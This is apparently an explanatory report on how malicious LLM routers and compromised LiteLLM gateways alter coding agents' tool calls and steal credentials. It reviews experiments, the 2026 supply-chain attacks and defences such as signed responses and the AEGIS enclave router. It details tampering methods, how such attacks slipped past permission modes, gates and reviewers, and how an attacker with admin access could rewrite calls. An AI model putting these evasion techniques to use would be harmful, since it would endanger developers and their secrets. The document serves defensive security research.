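To test the next step, Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 for each of four purposes: running hostile code, adding bugs to the user's program, stealing private data, and introducing malicious packages. About 70% of the calls ran shell commands, and the rest created or edited files.

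Normal and attacked runs are hard to compare because a model may respond differently each time, even without interference. The researchers therefore built SIDEL, a test system that records a normal run and then replays the provider's responses word for word. In each attacked run, SIDEL altered the response at one randomly chosen turn. The agents worked in isolated containers on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming tasks. Each of the 400 malicious calls ran once per task, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

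The router altered responses at four levels of subtlety:

- **Replacement:** the router discards the model's response and sends only the malicious call.
- **Addition:** it keeps the response and adds the malicious call after the legitimate ones.
- **Rewritten explanation:** it inserts the call and has a language model adjust the surrounding text to justify it.
- **Regeneration:** it has a model write a new response in which the malicious call fits in from the start, so there is no visible join.

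Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode at all four levels with automatic approval switched on. The agents blocked none of the 19,200 malicious calls across these 16 configurations. Since even the crudest replacement always got through, an attacker who faces no further checks gains nothing from a more careful disguise.

In one example, an agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries, and had begun by reading the relevant rule and its tests. At the fourth turn, the router inserted a command to download and run a script from the internet. The command had nothing to do with the bug, but the agent executed it without review.

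The attack also disrupted the legitimate work only a little. In tests of four models with Claude Code, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.91 percentage points for two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points for Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. A developer who judges the agent by whether the bug is fixed would probably not notice the attack. Switching to a better-behaved model does not help, because the router changes the response after the model has produced it.

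### Permission modes

Each agent offers several permission modes, and Fu and colleagues tested whether the stricter ones would help. The agents still blocked nothing.

| Agent | Modes tested | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | plan, acceptEdits, auto, bypassPermissions | 0% |
| Codex | Auto, Full Access | 0% |
| Cursor | Auto-review, Run Everything | 0% |
| OpenCode | Plan, Build with all actions allowed | 0% |

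The result for Claude Code's plan mode is surprising because that mode is supposed to let the agent only read files and propose changes. In the tested version, this restriction was an instruction to the model. Calls that the router adds don't come from the model, so the instruction has no effect on them.

Some modes have a language model review risky commands before they run. The review request goes through the same router, so the router's operator can change the verdict as well as the command. The reviewer can help catch a model's mistakes, but it cannot be relied on against an attacker who controls the router.

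Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions, because they wanted to measure automatic behaviour. The 0% therefore applies to agents that work without human approval, and does not mean that every agent is defenceless with its default settings.

This narrows Liu and colleagues' caveat but does not remove it. The agents' automatic checks did not stop an altered call from running, but a person might have. Neither study measured how often people would reject such a call. They would probably reject fewer when the router rewrites the explanation to match, or when they have already approved dozens of harmless commands. A sandbox can also limit the damage after the command runs. The SIDEL figures measure whether the agent blocked a call, not how many commands would have achieved the attacker's aim on a developer's own machine.

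Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact rates could differ elsewhere, since the experiment used only three programming tasks and one attempt for each combination. The 0% has a more general explanation, though, which is that none of the agents can compare the response it receives with the one the provider sent.

### Policy gates and anomaly screening

A developer can add checks on the agent's own machine, where the router cannot switch them off. Liu and colleagues tested a "fail-closed" policy gate, which blocks any shell command that downloads from a site or installs a package unless the site or package is on an approved list. The gate stopped all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless ones. All the harmless commands it blocked were installer downloads from mirror sites that were not on the approved list.

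Liu and colleagues call the gate the strongest control that developers can deploy immediately, but in a simple test, an attacker who knew how it worked got every malicious command past it. The gate is therefore useful against crude attacks sent to many users at once, but much less useful against someone who has studied the target.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of approved sites and packages with Claude Code and got a much worse result: the list blocked only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router altered the response. The results differ mainly because the attacks did. All of Liu and colleagues' samples were downloads or installations, which the gate checks, whereas many of Fu and colleagues' samples were other attacks, such as a file edit that introduces a bug, and contained no site or package to check.

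Anomaly screening covers more kinds of attack but is less precise. It scores each tool call by features such as risky shell syntax and arguments that look unusually random. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it flagged 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of those that swapped a package name and 50.9% of those that a router made only under certain conditions. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, or about 13 false alarms in a task with 200 calls. When the researchers tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, detection fell to 43.5% for plain injections and almost nothing for swapped packages.

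The researchers measured these rates on samples they generated with scripts. Real developers use a wider range of commands, so the false-positive rates could be higher in daily use.

### Review over a separate connection

Fu and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers, this time over a direct connection to the reviewing model's provider, so the router could no longer change the verdict. The reviewer received a summary of the task and the agent's recent calls, and judged each pending call by what it would do.

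The table gives Fu and colleagues' results for these reviewers and the approved list. The last column is the share of blocked calls that were harmless.

| Check | Replacement | Addition | Rewritten explanation | Regeneration | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
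| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

Review over a separate connection is clearly better than the built-in checks, but even the best reviewer let more than a third of the malicious calls through. With separate review, disguise helps the attacker, as three of the four reviewers did at least 12 percentage points worse against each of the subtler alterations than against plain replacement. File edits never triggered a review in these experiments, so 49 of the 400 malicious calls could not be caught.

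The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless, so it is not comparable with the 1.0% false-positive rate for Liu and colleagues' gate. When the router replaced responses, for example, the approved list blocked 650 calls, of which 231 (35.5%) were harmless. A false-positive rate would divide the 231 by all the harmless calls, including the many that passed. The raw counts give a better idea of the nuisance, with the approved list blocking about one harmless call every four or five runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about one every 15.

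An attacker can also try more than once. If a reviewer stops 64% of malicious calls and each attempt is independent, the chance that it stops three in a row is 0.64³, or about 26%. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because a developer who sees one suspicious call blocked may stop using the router. If calls are approved automatically and nobody is watching, the attempts could continue.

A developer who can reach a provider directly for reviews could often send the agent's main requests there too and stop using the router. A separate connection for reviews therefore makes most sense for someone who needs a router for one model but has direct access to another that can act as the reviewer.

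### Logs and stolen secrets

Liu and colleagues' remaining defence is a log that the user can add to but not alter. For each exchange, it records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response. Each entry is about 1.26 kilobytes, so a task with 200 calls needs roughly a quarter of a megabyte.

If an organisation comes to suspect a router, it can use the log to look up which sessions used that router, which commands came back and which credentials the router could have read. The log does not block anything, and it cannot prove that a router changed a response, because it records responses only as they arrived. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* advises developers to remove credentials from requests before logging them, so that the log does not become another store of secrets.

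Gates, screening and reviewers check only what comes back to the agent, so they cannot stop a router's operator from copying secrets out of the requests. Xie and colleagues make the same point about every defence that checks only responses. Signed responses would not help either, because the router reads the secret before the provider answers. Developers who have to use a router they do not control can keep credentials out of the files and prompts their agents read, give each credential as few permissions as possible, and replace any that passed through a router they later distrust.

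## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

An organisation that distrusts strangers' routers can run its own gateway. It then controls the machine that handles its agents' traffic, but it still has to trust the people who write the gateway's software. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway. These versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Neither attack is known to have changed an agent's responses, though an attacker who controls a gateway can change them.

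### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so a developer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic by changing the model name. Some developers install it as a library in their own Python programs. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a separate server that all their agents share. The gateway stores the organisation's provider keys, gives each team or agent its own key, tracks spending and logs requests. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI systems therefore end up in one place.

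The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public site for Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Many of these installations come from automated systems, which often reinstall software each time they test or build a program. Some people have LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and other tools install it automatically.

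### How the March attackers got in

The March attack began with the compromise of Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates that compromise to 19 March and links it to a wider campaign that hit several other software projects before and after LiteLLM.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in the system that tested and published their software. The system installed the Trivy scanner without pinning it to one version. It ran every step in a shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. It also stored permanent publishing credentials where any program in that environment could find them. When the compromised scanner ran, it could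 copy the credential for PyPI.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code therefore never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code, and a developer who read that source before installing would have found nothing wrong.

### What the March versions did

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 carried the malware in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 also had it in a startup file, which Python runs whenever any Python program starts in the same installation. The malware could therefore run even if nobody on the computer ever used LiteLLM.

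FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. If it found a credential for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers, it read all the secrets stored there and tried to spread to every server in the group. It also tried to install a hidden program that would give the attackers lasting access.

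FutureSearch, an AI research company, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and the processes multiplied until an engineer's computer crashed. The engineer had installed LiteLLM unintentionally, through a plugin in the code editor Cursor.

The attackers then tried to slow the response. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes how bots flooded the public GitHub thread about the problem while the attackers used a stolen maintainer account to close the thread.

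LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff carried out the quarantine. A 40-minute window would also have closed at 11:19, before FutureSearch's discovery, which Integrity360 dates to 11:48.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI would have expected roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, and

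119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 0.46.

Nearly half of all installations (40% to 50%, according to PyPI) took the newest version automatically, and the rest specified an older one.

The number of victims is less certain, because one automated system can download a package many times. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The AI recruiting firm Mercor confirmed a security incident that investigators traced to LiteLLM, according to a blog post by xgabriel that cites Fortune. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected because the image used pinned versions. The attack therefore mainly affected developers' computers, automated build systems and gateways that organisations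 had assembled themselves.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but an attacker got through the new one seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a settings file published by mistake exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the system.

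The agents on that system needed a GitHub credential to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained control of all the company's code. The attacker then stole more credentials, including those of two engineers.

Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. A few days before the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Wang acknowledges that the owner's credential would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

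The table compares the two attacks. The times and downloads for the March attack come from PyPI, and those for the October attack come from *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Cornelißen and Martin, 2026).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Built by LiteLLM's own release system | No | Yes |
| Official container images affected | No | Yes |
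| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October malware also ran whenever Python started, and took provider keys directly from the gateway's database. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

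### Stolen keys and altered responses

LiteLLM, PyPI and FutureSearch all describe the March malware as a credential stealer, and none of them mentions altered model responses. Accounts of the October attack also describe theft. Some responses may still have been altered, because the attackers may have gained more than the victims' secrets. The March malware tried to install a program for lasting access. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the October version could load further code from a remote server.

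An attacker who can run code on a gateway can change whatever passes through it. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the file for the gateway's server. The attackers could have used that file to rewrite tool calls instead of to steal passwords, and every agent that used the gateway would have received the altered calls.

A thief with a stolen provider key can run up the victim's bill but cannot intercept traffic between the victim's agent and its model. The gateway's master key is more dangerous because it gives a thief who can reach the gateway over the network administrator access.

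### How an administrator can change responses

Prompt injection tricks a model into producing a harmful response. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* examines whether an attacker could instead hijack the response directly by taking over the gateway. It describes flaws that let a user with few privileges become an administrator and then run code on the server.

An administrator can redirect traffic by changing the gateway's settings, which list each model's name and the address of the server that provides it. If an attacker changes an address, the agent's requests go to a server the attacker controls, which can then alter the answers as a malicious router would. The agent still requests the same model from the same gateway, so nothing changes on its side.

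The other method uses callbacks, pieces of code that the gateway runs at set points before or after a model call. Organisations use them for jobs such as logging requests or removing personal data from responses. A callback that runs after the model answers can also rewrite a tool call, for example by adding a password upload to a command that runs tests.

A filter on prompts cannot detect this, because it checks only what goes into the model. A filter on responses does better only if it runs after the malicious callback. If r is the model's response, f the filter and c the callback, the agent may receive

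r̃ = c(f(r)).

The callback changes r after the filter approves it. Even if the filter runs last, an attacker with administrator access may be able to switch it off. A check on the agent's machine avoids this problem, but the client-side checks tested against dishonest routers missed many harmful calls.

Unlike a stranger's router, a compromised gateway can identify each agent by its key. An attacker could therefore use a callback to alter only the calls of an agent that can make payments or change production software. A test run with another agent's key would not detect the tampering.

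### Flaws that could give this access

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the cloud-security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. An attacker who found one of these gateways could log in and take it over without exploiting a software flaw or compromising a software release.

Wiz's researchers also used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code and found two serious flaws. The part of the gateway that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, accepted any token as proof of identity. The researchers confirmed this flaw on hundreds of public gateways. The other flaw was in a feature for writing custom guardrails, which are meant to make model traffic safer. It let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the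 server, and the attacker could then control all the model traffic passing through it.

Other researchers found more ways to break into LiteLLM. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four exploit chains, or sequences of attack steps, developed around the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. In October, Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) reported a warning about two flaws, and Woollacott's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (2026) urged users to install the fixes immediately.

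The most recent disclosure, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026), is dated 6 December and describes a critical flaw that lets an attacker read files from the server without logging in. Reading a file does not itself change a response, but an attacker who finds the master key in one can use it to become an administrator.

These findings superseded Dholakia and Jaff's statement in March that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in.

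### Attacks on exposed gateways

Attackers were exploiting such gateways by the summer. In August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, reported attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers collected credentials, set up lasting access and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A week later, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported similar attacks on Wiz's decoy servers.

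Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 recorded requests that abused LiteLLM's function for testing whether the gateway can reach a provider. Attackers told the gateway to test a server they controlled, to try to make it send its provider key there. The requests seemed to come from one automated tool that kept changing its IP address, usually after exactly 159 attempts.

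These attackers may have targeted keys and computing power because both are easy to turn into money. Altering an agent's commands takes more knowledge of the victim but requires much the same access. Victims may also be less likely to notice altered commands than a sudden bill or an overloaded server.

### Which remedies help

Pinning would have protected users in March if it also covered indirect dependencies. FutureSearch's engineer could not have pinned LiteLLM by hand without knowing that the plugin used it. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. Users of container images have to pin the image's hash, because a name such as "latest" can point to a different image from one day to the next. In October, both "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images.

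PyPI also suggests a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore packages published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both attacks, since LiteLLM and PyPI removed the malicious packages within three hours. But a cooldown only works if someone else finds the malware before it ends. Someone noticed the March version because it crashed a computer, but malware that caused no visible problems for a week would get past a three-day cooldown.

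Both measures make it harder to patch quickly. In March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. Anyone still running that version in December would have been exposed to the file-reading flaw, which affects all versions before 1.103.10. Organisations therefore need a way to install urgent fixes without accepting every new release. PyPI advises pairing a cooldown with a scanner that flags known flaws, so that users can install security updates without waiting.

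Signatures would have helped against the March attack but not the October one. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images, and Dholakia and Jaff hoped this would keep users safe even if someone stole the publishing credentials. In October, the attacker controlled the release system, which built and signed the malicious version. As with signed model files, a valid signature showed where the software came from but not whether it was safe.

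Separate, limited keys reduce the damage from theft. An organisation can give each provider key a spending limit and run the gateway under an account that cannot read other systems' secrets. The Kubernetes part of the March malware would then have had much less to steal. LiteLLM's own agents lacked such limits. A credential that could only propose changes to a few projects would not have let the attacker publish a release. Limited keys do little against altered responses, however, because the gateway still handles every response.

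Restricting administrative access addresses that danger more directly. The administrator interface does not need to be on the public internet, and an organisation should replace any default master key before using the gateway. It can also require a second person to approve new callbacks and changes to model addresses. A rule like this failed in the October attack because two stolen credentials counted as two people. Approval that requires a physical device would be harder to fake, as long as an administrator cannot switch the requirement off.

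A firewall outside the gateway adds protection that the gateway's administrator cannot remove. Most gateways need to contact only a few providers and internal systems, so the firewall can block everything else. This would have stopped a gateway from sending stolen secrets to the look-alike servers used in March and October, and would block redirection to an attacker's server. It would not stop a callback from rewriting a response on the gateway.

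To detect that kind of change, an organisation needs records from both sides of the gateway. The harness can record each tool call it receives, and some providers let customers look up the responses they sent. If the two differ, something in between changed the call. The gateway's own log can't replace these records, because an attacker who controls the server can edit it. Comparing hashes would raise many false alarms, because gateways routinely convert responses between providers' formats. Comparing tool names and arguments works better, but it reveals a harmful command only after the provider has sent it, and usually after the agent has run it.

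## Protecting a model's response on its way to the agent

Two proposals from 2026 would let an agent detect an altered tool call before running it. In one, providers would sign their responses so that the agent can refuse any tool call that does not match its signature. The other, a router called AEGIS, needs nothing new from providers. It handles traffic inside protected hardware, where the router's operator cannot read or alter it.

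### What a provider would sign

To sign its responses, a provider computes each signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature belongs to a particular response. If a router changes the response, the check fails. An existing email standard called DKIM works in a similar way. The sender's mail system signs each message, and the recipient's system can check the signature no matter how many servers relayed the message.

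Liu and colleagues propose signing tool calls too. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, their signature would cover the model's name, the tool's name, its arguments, the finish reason and a number chosen by the client. Signing the model's name would expose a router that sends the request to a cheaper model, because the response would come back signed with the cheaper model's name. Signing the tool's name and arguments would stop a router from turning a request to read a file into a shell command, or replacing an installer's address with an attacker's. The finish reason records why the model stopped, for example to wait for a tool's result. A router that changes it can make some agents repeat an action.

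The client sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with its request, and the provider copies it into the signed response. This prevents replay, in which a router saves a genuine signed command and returns it later. For example, a command that correctly emptied a folder on Monday could destroy a day's work if the router returned it again on Tuesday.

### The check before execution

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a working version called sign-c. A small program on the developer's machine, the shim, sits between the harness and the router, and a second program at the provider's end signs each response. For the response to request q at turn t of session s, it signs

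b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where c stands for the tool calls and finish reason, H is a hash function and κ puts its input into a standard form. The session and turn numbers prevent replay, as the nonce does in Liu and colleagues' proposal. The shim computes the same four items from the request it sent and the tool calls it received. It passes the calls to the harness only if they match b and the signature is valid.

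The standard form is necessary because honest routers often reorder the fields of a response or change its spacing, and either change would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. For a response, κ keeps only the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, plus the finish reason.

In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, a malicious router redirected the agent in 74.6% of cases without sign-c and in none with it. The shim rejected all 411 altered responses from two sets of coding tasks, while the best detector of suspicious content caught 30% in one set and 9% in the other. The shim accepted all 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses it checked. Signing, checking and encryption together added about 3 milliseconds to a call that typically took the model 18 seconds.

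One of Luo and colleagues' examples shows why content detectors do so badly. Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The router changed one function name in the agent's edit, so the site would display text from strangers without first making it harmless. All the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The altered line looked like ordinary code, but it no longer matched its signature.

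Luo and colleagues found no false alarms, but only for responses with reordered fields or changed spacing. They did not test responses that a router had reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats, although gateways such as LiteLLM routinely convert formats.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signing scheme that covers both. A trusted intermediary that changes a response adds a signed receipt for the change, and the client can follow the receipts back to the original. For a streamed response, which arrives in chunks, the scheme keeps a running hash:

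chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ),

where Hᵢ is the hash of chunk i and its position, and ‖ means joining the two values. Removing, adding or reordering a chunk changes every later value. The provider can sign the running value at intervals as well as at the end. That matters for an agent that acts on a tool call before the whole response has arrived, since a single signature at the end would come too late.

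A dishonest router could also delete the signature and pass the response off as coming from a provider that does not sign. The client therefore has to know in advance which providers sign and what their public keys are. The sign-c shim fetches this information directly from the provider or comes with it built in. Neither method helps if the router's operator also supplies the shim, as a reseller with its own installation package might.

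### What a signature leaves open

Signatures cannot protect passwords and other secrets in a request, because the router reads the request first. Luo and colleagues added a separate layer that encrypts the request between the shim and the provider's end, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. This protects the secrets, but the provider must decrypt requests as well as sign responses.

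The five items in Liu and colleagues' proposal also leave the request unprotected. A router could add an instruction to the prompt, leave the nonce unchanged and receive a harmful tool call with a valid signature from the provider. This gap is serious because Luo and colleagues redirected agents on 98.9% of tasks in Agent Security Bench by altering requests, compared with 89.1% by altering responses. Their design closes the gap because the shim signs each request and the signed response includes the request's hash.

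Finally, a signature does not protect the agent against a dishonest signer. Guan points out that it does not prove which weights produced a response or rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider.

### Provider support by December 2026

No major provider appears to offer signed tool calls as of December 2026. Liu and colleagues found none in April. Hive forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and tested its whole catalogue on 1 October. Its *Model Receipts* states that the providers do not sign their output. Hive signs its own receipt for each call, but the receipt shows what Hive recorded, so a customer who relies on it is trusting another intermediary.

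On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledged that users still cannot check which model answered them. It introduced FlashProve, a prototype that goes further than a signature. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that those weights produced each response. A provider that secretly swapped the model could not produce a valid proof.

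FlashProve is far too slow for everyday use by agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU work as running the model normally. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, and not one of Anthropic's own. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes and about 17 seconds to check. If a task had 200 such calls, the client would download

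200 × 18.78 MB ≈ 3.8 GB

of proofs and spend 57 minutes checking them. An agent could check a few high-impact calls this way, such as payments, or an auditor could check a sample afterwards.

Ordinary signatures, by contrast, took about 2 milliseconds each to produce in Luo and colleagues' tests, so computing time cannot explain why providers do without them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to benefit users, routers and providers at each stage of its introduction. Providers may see little to gain from making resellers safer, especially resellers they never authorised. *VeriRouter* (October 2026), like earlier designs, assumes that every provider publishes a key and signs its responses, which providers have not done.

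### How AEGIS handles a request

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids that dependence. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The router's operator still controls accounts, scheduling and billing, which run on the ordinary part of the machine, called the host. Only the code that carries requests and responses runs in the enclave.

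A request passes through six steps, of which the first two happen once per version of the software:

1. **Build.** The operator publishes the enclave's source code with exact instructions for building it, signs this release and records it in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The client reviews the code and builds it too.
2. **Measurement.** The build produces a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program that the enclave will load. If the client's result matches the published one, the client pins it as m*.
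3. **Attestation.** At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine sends the enclave a nonce. The hardware returns a signed statement with the measurement of the running program, the nonce and a hash of the enclave's encryption certificate.
4. **Client check.** The client's program verifies the hardware's signature and confirms that the measurement equals m*, the nonce is the one it sent, and the certificate belongs to the current connection. It also refuses an enclave in debugging mode, which would let the host look inside.
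5. **Release.** Only now does the client send the request, encrypted so that the enclave alone can read it.
6. **Forwarding.** The host chooses a provider account, and the enclave looks up that provider's address in a list fixed in its own code. It sends the request on unchanged and returns the response unchanged, chunk by chunk. The host receives only figures such as the token count, for billing.

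The order of the last three steps protects secrets. Some earlier enclave routers let the client check the evidence after receiving the response, when a dishonest host could already have read the request. The fixed list of addresses also protects secrets, because without it the host could make an uncompromised enclave send everything to the attacker.

### Confidentiality and faithful relay

Xie and colleagues state what AEGIS promises as games between the host and a client. For confidentiality, the host picks two requests, b₀ and b₁, that look the same from outside in such things as length and timing. The client sends one of them, b_β, where β is 0 or 1 at random, and the host guesses which. If β′ is the guess, the design is confidential when

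|Pr[β′ = β] − ½| ≤ negl(λ).

A host that learned nothing would guess correctly half the time, so the left side measures the host's advantage over random guessing. The term negl(λ) quickly becomes too small to matter as λ grows, where λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys.

For faithful relay, let b be the request that the client submits and b′ the one the provider receives. Let r be the provider's response and r′ the one the client accepts. The design relays faithfully when

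Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ negl(λ).

An ordinary router cannot give this guarantee. The host can still cut off a response or refuse to forward a request, but the client then sees a failure rather than a completed response with something missing.

The researchers prove both properties assuming that the hardware and encryption are sound and that the enclave's program forwards everything unchanged without leaking it. They support the assumption about the program with code review and tests, and leave a full machine-checked proof to future work.

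### Tests of AEGIS

Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks from Liu and colleagues' router study: rewriting a command, swapping a package name, rewriting only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The attacks all need access to readable traffic, which AEGIS removes, so these results are not success rates from many attempts. A recording of the host's network traffic during a live session contained only encrypted data.

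The enclave added little delay. AEGIS took a median of 5.7 milliseconds for a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same router without an enclave. Over 200 calls, the full 5.7 milliseconds adds up to just over a second. Larger requests took longer, with 1 megabyte taking 52 milliseconds and 4 megabytes taking 183. Coding agents' requests grow because they resend their history with every call, but even 200 calls of 1 megabyte each would add only about ten seconds to a task.

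The trusted relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for a client to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten security flaws in the code, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither flagged the clean version.

Ten flaws are too few to show that such a review is dependable. Even a review that catches all ten could have a true detection rate of only about 70%, and a hostile author would hide a flaw more carefully than researchers setting a test. The coding agent also has to reach its model directly, not through the router under review. The 851 lines leave out the enclave toolkit, the base image and the build tools, which the client has to trust or have someone else check.

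### An honest provider and a correct client

Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and model are trustworthy. If a backdoored model produces a command that uploads passwords, AEGIS delivers it unchanged, and a signature scheme would certify it as authentic.

The enclave also verifies only the service it connects to directly. One of the three services tested was OpenRouter, itself a router. AEGIS can guarantee that a request reaches OpenRouter unread and unaltered, but OpenRouter then reads it and forwards it to another company. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, writes that OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention offer after Dragos's findings about stolen secrets. Xie and colleagues suggest that each router in a chain could require attestation from the next, but their prototype does not do this.

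The client program performs every check, so it must be correct. A user who installs it from the router's operator without reviewing it gains nothing from those checks. Updates to the enclave raise the same problem, because each new version has a new measurement. A client can accept a new measurement signed by a key it trusts instead of rebuilding the code, but its security then depends on whoever holds that key.

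Attestation identifies the program that is running but does not show that it is harmless. An enclave that loaded the malicious LiteLLM release from October, which stole passwords, would still have produced a valid attestation. AEGIS therefore relies on the client to review the source before pinning a measurement, so the amount of code matters. Xie and colleagues counted 1,236 lines in AEGIS and, by the same method, 10,434 in the nearest comparable enclave router.

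The host can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Researchers have previously reconstructed parts of a streamed answer from its token lengths alone, and a router's operator is better placed to do this than a distant eavesdropper. Padding every message to a standard size would hide the lengths, but AEGIS does not yet do so.

A third design, TrustedARI, also from June, uses no enclaves. It changes the TLS handshake so that the agent and router jointly connect to the provider and neither sees the other's private data. Verik Editorial's *The Router That Was Trust-Native* reports that constructing each request takes 0.19 seconds of computation and 0.58 megabytes of traffic. For a small request, that is many times the overhead of AEGIS, but TrustedARI doesn't require trust in a hardware maker or changes by providers.

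### Physical attacks on enclaves

AEGIS also assumes that the hardware works as promised and leaves physical attacks out of scope. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two cost under $1,000.

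WireTap and TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation, because they recovered secret keys that processors use to prove that an enclave is genuine. Someone with such a key can forge evidence for a program running outside any enclave, and a client's check would accept the forgery. TEE.fail also used forged evidence to bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's stated protection for its H100 chip also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

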